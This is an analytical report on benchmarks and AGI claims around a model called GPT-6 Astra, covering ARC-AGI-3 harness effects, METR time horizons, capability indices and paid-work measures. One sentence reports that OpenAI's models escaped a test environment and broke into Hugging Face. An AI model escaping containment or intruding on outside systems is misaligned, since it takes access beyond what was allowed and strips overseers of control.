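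OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company has a test for roughly this purpose, GDPval, which is made of tasks from real occupations. But EconoTimes (2026), a news site, points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. The launch results therefore didn't show whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition, which was the obvious one to check.

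Combined scores didn't settle much either. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two of them. Astra ranked clearly first on the index from the research group Epoch AI, which merges more than 50 benchmarks. On the index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 61, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both indices use real tests of the same model, but they include different tests and combine them differently.

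TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that journalists at Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and then back to 4.2. OpenAI attributed most such differences to ordinary variation between test runs.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

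The most widely repeated result after the launch was a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. Earlier editions used static puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games, all of which people can solve, and doesn't explain the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out how each game behaves and what it is supposed to achieve, and then plan how to do it.

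*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning settings.

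| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The choice of harness changes the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. With the adapter and no reasoning, the model scores higher than it does with the standard harness at full effort. More reasoning doesn't always help with the standard harness, where "none" scores much higher than "low". The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7 per cent.

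On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, an enormous improvement. Many reports, including TNW's own first article, instead compared Sol's 7.8 with the 99.9 per cent Astra scored on a different harness. Rival models had also gained a lot from a change of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes roughly tripling Sol's score by retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history. According to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. So Astra's near-perfect score doesn't show that it can do something its rivals can't, though the standard-harness results are better evidence of that.

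The higher score is still legitimate. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so comparing a model with them seems fairer if it can keep its train of thought and not only its notes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes results from both.

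Huxiu goes further and suggests borrowing the "reaction norm" from biology, which describes how the same genes produce different traits in different environments. Testers could draw a curve for each model that shows its ability across a range of harnesses. The curve would be more informative than either score alone, but it would add another dimension to maps that are already long.

The comparison with people is unusually good for an AI benchmark. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up, the baseline is somewhat higher than the standard of a typical player. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per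 level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the foundation does not think these results show that AGI has been reached. It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated in September that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of human intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Gary Marcus thought the result impressive, but his main question in *Hot take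 on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) was how robust the ability would be in open-ended work.

Chollet's measure of intelligence also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, which the number of actions in a game leaves out. Joscha Bach, a researcher Musser interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet first. By that standard, Astra is still a slow learner, however few moves it makes. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet himself took the result seriously enough to bring forward his forecast for AGI, and said progress was twice as fast as he had expected.

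### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus answered Huang within hours. He had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Marcus wrote, in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Shortened a little, they are:

1. Follow the plot of a new film and answer questions about it.
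2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
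10. Turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage regarded eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Unlike most schemes in this field, theirs has a pass mark and a deadline.

The September results bear directly on only a few of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the fourth, although its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Evidence on the tenth came within days of the AGI claims, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra had put the proof into a formal language and verified it. The task covers arbitrary proofs, so one success is not enough, but it would be odd to call the ability doubtful now. Neither the AGI Society nor OpenAI reported a trial of the film, the novel, the legal briefs or the prize-worthy books. Astra was therefore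 a long way from eight confirmed passes, though the missing results don't show that it failed.

Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he had helped write the definition behind Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score and then switched to the ten tasks. The first objection is strong. Three tasks require prize-winning work, and a system that can do only the other seven falls one short of passing. It would therefore have to match the very best people in at least one field, and almost every human would fail. The second objection is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage had published their list well before the AGI Score existed. But Marcus did have two standards available when Astra came out, and he could choose between them after seeing what it could do.

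### Why results from several systems do not add up

Astra checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but a more capable internal model found it. The AGI Society notes that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

Suppose model A passes five of ten tests and model B passes the other five. A table that pools their results shows ten passes, but no existing system passes more than five. The two models joined together might well be an AGI by the chosen standard, but the combination would still need testing. It would have to choose the right model for each job and pass work between them without losing anything, and it might fail at a job that requires both at once. The Knoxville group worried about this kind of "big switch statement", but the models in a pooled table haven't been joined even in that way.

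A new model can often do what its predecessor did, but it can also get worse in some areas while improving in others. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on a benchmark weighted by economic value, on customer support for banks, on scientific programming and on reasoning over long texts, according to TNW. An entry of "earlier GPT models only" in the table above is therefore a reason to run the test again.

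The same caution applies when one model is tested in different harnesses. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code, and it built a few tools for each game, including map readers, planners and, in one case, a program to predict guards' movements. The foundation describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help. If a company reported mathematics results from one harness, games from another and office work from a third, each figure could be accurate, but the combined profile might not describe any product that people can use.

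### What became of the 2012 milestones

Adams and colleagues' roadmap allows a longer-term comparison because its milestones predate all of these systems. It set no pass marks, so the table gives the closest results and what they don't cover.

| Milestone | Nearest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool learning | none reported for Astra | play with objects and people |
| Reading comprehension | full marks for GPT-5 in reading and writing | the picture books at the start of the curriculum |
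| Story or scene comprehension | language models retell written stories well | one system that can turn a story into a film and a film into a story |
| School learning | top marks in school exams | a place in a real class, and getting along with classmates |
| Video-game learning | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | commercial games with moving pictures and sound |
| Coffee test | none reported for Astra | a robot body and a stranger's kitchen |
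| Nilsson's employment test | some computer-based work | most jobs, including the manual ones |

Of the Knoxville group's goals, reading can most plausibly be called finished. On school, Brockman recalled in the Stratechery interview that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on an Advanced Placement biology exam, but an exam was only half of what the group wanted.

Video-game learning is the most interesting case because ARC-AGI-3 meets the group's most important condition, that developers cannot prepare for each game in advance. Most earlier successes did not meet it. OpenAI mentions in its July article that Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but people have been writing guides to that game for twenty years. Astra learned games it had not seen and needed fewer moves than people. The milestone has been reached in a simplified form, and somebody could now test the full version with new commercial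 games.

Nobody seems to have published a complete run of the coffee test. Astra would have to control a robot to take it, and a spilled cup might be the fault of the robot's hand rather than of Astra. Nilsson's test has the same difficulty, since many of its jobs are manual. Progress is easy to see on computer-based tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes for Sol.

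Video games and reading had advanced the most by 2019, when most of these results were still years away. Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged that year that the roadmap had been "a much better guide for AGI progress than forecasts", but thought it debatable how much true progress the advances represented. Both judgements have held up. The same two areas have advanced the most since then, and people still disagree about what those advances mean.

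### What to do about the disagreement

By mid-September, well-informed people had reached opposite conclusions about the same model. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he still thought AGI had arrived with the first large language models. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. More test results would probably not resolve the dispute, since they mostly agree on what the model can do.

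*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI before anyone uses them to judge machines. Version 1.7 has five scored criteria and an audit of who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify that result and who may revise the definition. The paper tests the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance and failed under those based on levels, human psychology or learning efficiency. The result was unclear under economic definitions because nobody had the evidence to show whether AI was replacing workers.

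ARC Prize's behaviour supports this approach. It had stated in advance what a near-perfect score would not prove, so its refusal to declare AGI in September didn't look like an excuse. One objection is that the scheme is untried. One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the trial, and the paper itself calls for independent testing. A fixed standard can also be the wrong one, and it gives developers a target. The hardest problem may be getting powerful organisations to keep to a procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft had one that involved independent experts, but they dropped it after six months.

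Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop using AGI as the goal and instead pursue several specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. They describe a "goal lottery", in which money, fashion or luck decides what a field works on. They also coin "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. In 2025 they already feared that Chollet's puzzles would become one more high score for journalists to chase. The misleading comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 per cent partly supports that fear.

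But the same benchmark also led to the fair comparison and a careful study of how people and machines learn the same games. A narrower goal might not have produced either. Goertzel remembers that researchers adopted the term AGI when anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase", and an ambitious shared goal helped them keep going. If people need a unifying alternative, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a kinder goal than AGI but no easier to measure. Researchers can't stop companies from using the term AGI, so the group's advice is most useful inside a laboratory or funding body, where people can ask which skill a project is meant to improve and how anyone would know.

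In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that no threshold of capability brings immediate economic effects, because companies need years to build products and organisations need years to change how they work. If they are right, it matters little whether Astra is an AGI. Markets hardly reacted in the days after Huang's post, for reasons Roytburg (2026) explains in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. This supports the argument only weakly, since investors may have disbelieved Huang or already expected the news. Huxiu suggests that the important change could come without any announcement, as companies reorganise around AI, cut staff and lose the skills they would need to go back.

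The argument works better for general labels than for particular abilities, although people can attach immediate consequences to a label by contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. Some abilities matter as soon as a system has them, especially when an attacker can use them without reorganising anything. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and had set Astra to search them for weaknesses.

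## Measures of progress that do not start from a list of abilities

Researchers can also track progress without deciding which abilities make up intelligence. They can measure how long the tasks a model completes are, combine its results on existing benchmarks, or give it work that people have been paid to do. They then don't have to settle whether working memory is a kind of memory or an executive function. But they still have to choose the tasks, which raises many of the same problems as capability maps.

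### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known of these measures, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience do each task as fast as they can, and METR averages the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
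2. The model attempts each task six times, in a harness that gives it tools.
3. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review any that look like cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 4 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are even at 4 hours, 2 to 1 at 2 hours and 4 to 1 at 1 hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80 per cent chance, so its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is 1 hour. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

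From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the earlier rate.

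The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error, since METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

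Estimates are especially uncertain near the top of the range, where there are few tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time could hide a change in how fast models were improving.

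### The choice of tasks

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's developers, wrote in a METR (2026) note on its limitations that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. At those ratios, a model with a 5-hour software horizon would have a visual computer use horizon of 3 to 8 minutes. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee.

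If METR added tasks in office software and kitchens to its suite, its single figure would fall, and how far would depend on how many it added. Capability maps have the same problem, because their designers must decide how many points each ability is worth.

Even two sets of technical tasks can give very different time horizons. METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, while *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applied the idea to another machine-learning benchmark, estimated 14.5 hours for the same model. The growth rates are closer, since WeirdML horizons doubled every 4.8 months, which is between METR's earlier and later rates.

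Length also explains only part of a task's difficulty. On METR tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon does not show what the failures had in common. Someone would have to read through them and name the weaknesses, and those names would closely resemble entries on a capability map.

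METR has mostly used tasks that software can mark, which suit AI well because developers can train models on similar ones. The November report therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The newest models still came out "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

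Benchmark tasks may differ greatly from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from other scores, and some employee requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. This could explain much of the gap, so the direction of Naam's result is more convincing than its size.

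Longer horizons will also be harder to define. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in under ten months. But people usually do month-long projects with colleagues, and Kwa noted in January that none of METR's tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person. Anyone measuring a one-month horizon would first have to decide whether the model gets a manager's comments along the way.

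### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI starts from benchmarks that already exist. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined nearly 40 of them at first and has grown since. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on one scale, using an idea from item response theory:

expected score = *S*(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

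*S* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when capability equals difficulty. Each benchmark's slope describes how sharply its scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results.

This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an easy test and model B scores 50 per cent on a hard one. Model C takes both tests, scoring 88 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, C's ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore four units harder, and B is four units ahead of A.

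Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The units have no natural meaning; a gain of 10 is half the distance between those two models. A time horizon in hours is much easier to picture.

The index can track progress for longer than any one benchmark because Epoch AI includes both SuperGLUE, which models mastered years ago, and tests that current models still mostly fail. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR used the index to check whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

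A rise in the index does not show which abilities improved. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three. Those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch warned that the acceleration might not extend to other work.

A single scale also puts tests in one order of difficulty. Most people score nearly perfectly on simple visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can represent both orders, so an index fitted to models is a poor way to decide whether a model has reached human level.

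### How few dimensions the differences need

One number can summarise many benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists use factor analysis, the method behind the general intelligence factor *g*, to check this in people, and several groups have applied it to AI. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that one general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores.

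Later results are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 per cent for a group of leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

The share of variance that the first dimension accounts for depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among five tests has the same correlation *r*, that share is (1 + 4*r*) ÷ 5. The average correlation in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is 0.82, which gives 86 per cent.

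*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two rival statistical models at opposite extremes. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability unrelated to the rest, and in the other, a single factor explains everything the benchmarks have in common. The evidence is much closer to the second. If all 110 of the lowest-level entries in DeepMind's taxonomy behaved like these benchmarks, a dozen well-chosen tests would rank models almost as well as the whole taxonomy.

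Ranking models is only one use of a map, though. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them lack. If every model in an analysis scored zero for storing memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on the AGI Score, the scores would not vary and the analysis would miss the weakness, however serious it was. The analyses also rely on existing benchmarks, and Burnell and colleagues found few good ones for attention, metacognition or social cognition. Nobody yet knows whether those abilities would follow the general factor.

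Some existing benchmarks are exceptions too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. This may be because strong models were already close to full marks on HumanEval, so their scores varied little.

The general factor may also partly reflect how similar the models are. Most of them learned from similar text by similar methods, and newer models with more computing power tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, spelling and running scores rise together because both improve with age, but among ten-year-olds alone, the good spellers may be no faster than the rest. A robot controller, or a system that learns mainly by acting in the world, could break the pattern found in language models.

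The number of factors has also varied between studies. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, which correspond roughly to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the three-factor model fitted the data less well than social scientists usually require, as the original researchers had expected with so few language models. A general factor is a good summary of the language models people have tested so far, but it is weak evidence about what general intelligence is made of.

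### Jobs that somebody paid for

A third approach measures AI by the paid work it can do, as Nilsson suggested in 2005. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 projects from the freelance market. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, these represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work in 23 fields, or about 25 hours per project. The fields include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as what a paying client would accept.

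The best AI agent managed 2.5 per cent at the launch, or 6 of the 240 projects. Eight months later, The Decoder reported these results:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |

Fable 5 has a substantial lead, but the next two models are only about five projects apart, and a different sample of jobs could easily reverse their order.

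These figures are far lower than one might expect from time horizons. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If its odds of success halved with each doubling of length, as in the earlier example, it would complete a 25-hour task about a third of the time, but it completed about 4 per cent of these projects. Much of the freelance work is visual, and a client can reject a result for reasons that no automatic test would detect.

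The choice of tasks is easier to justify when they come from paid work, because somebody wanted each one done. But the index covers only self-contained projects that a freelancer can deliver as files. It leaves out the work of the dishwasher and the marriage counsellor in Nilsson's sample, and much ordinary office work, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood something. OpenAI's GDPval also tests tasks rather than whole jobs, in which a worker also has to decide which tasks need doing.

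Weighting the jobs by price may do little to account for how hard they are for a machine. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between what a task paid and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid programming jobs.

Some measures of work also rely on a list of abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law and finance, each giving more weight to the capabilities that appear more often in that field's tasks. The weights therefore have a justification that most AGI maps lack, but it applies only to that field.

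### How they compare with capability maps

| | Time horizon | Statistical index | Paid work | Capability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it give a trend? | Yes, in hours | Yes, in arbitrary units | Yes, once models pass some jobs | Only while the entries and weights stay fixed |
| Can it locate a weakness? | Not without studying the failures | No | Roughly, by type of job | Yes, if the map has the right entry and a good test |
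| Can people extend it without breaking the series? | Yes, but long tasks are expensive | Yes, if enough models take old and new tests | With difficulty | A profile, yes; a total usually changes |
| Does it say anything about generality? | Only within the fields tested | As much as its benchmarks cover | Across the jobs sampled | It tries to, but depends on the list |

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from about 170 tasks to 228 and compared the old trend with one that used the new estimates wherever they existed. Both trends had a doubling time of 196 days. Some of this agreement was guaranteed because both trends used the same figures for the oldest models, but most capability maps cannot show even this much agreement when someone adds an entry.

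The labor needed for the next extension is a bigger obstacle. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

An index is easier to extend because other people build the benchmarks, but it needs models that score between the extremes on both old and new tests. If every model gets full marks on the old test and zero on the new one, nobody can tell how much harder the new test is.

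Extending a sample of paid work is difficult because once AI can do a kind of job cheaply, clients stop hiring freelancers for it. A new sample from the market will then contain fewer of the jobs that AI does well, so the automation rate could fall even while AI improves. Keeping the old jobs avoids this, but after a few years they may no longer represent what people pay for.

The AGI Score, a map of abilities, exposed a weakness in GPT-5's memory that METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index would be unlikely to isolate, since both consist of self-contained pieces of work. The map is less useful for following progress in areas where a model already has full marks, as GPT-5 did in mathematics, because no later model can score higher. By contrast, the best result on METR's measure rose from about 2 hours for GPT-5 to 27 hours in November 2026, though on a newer set of tasks.
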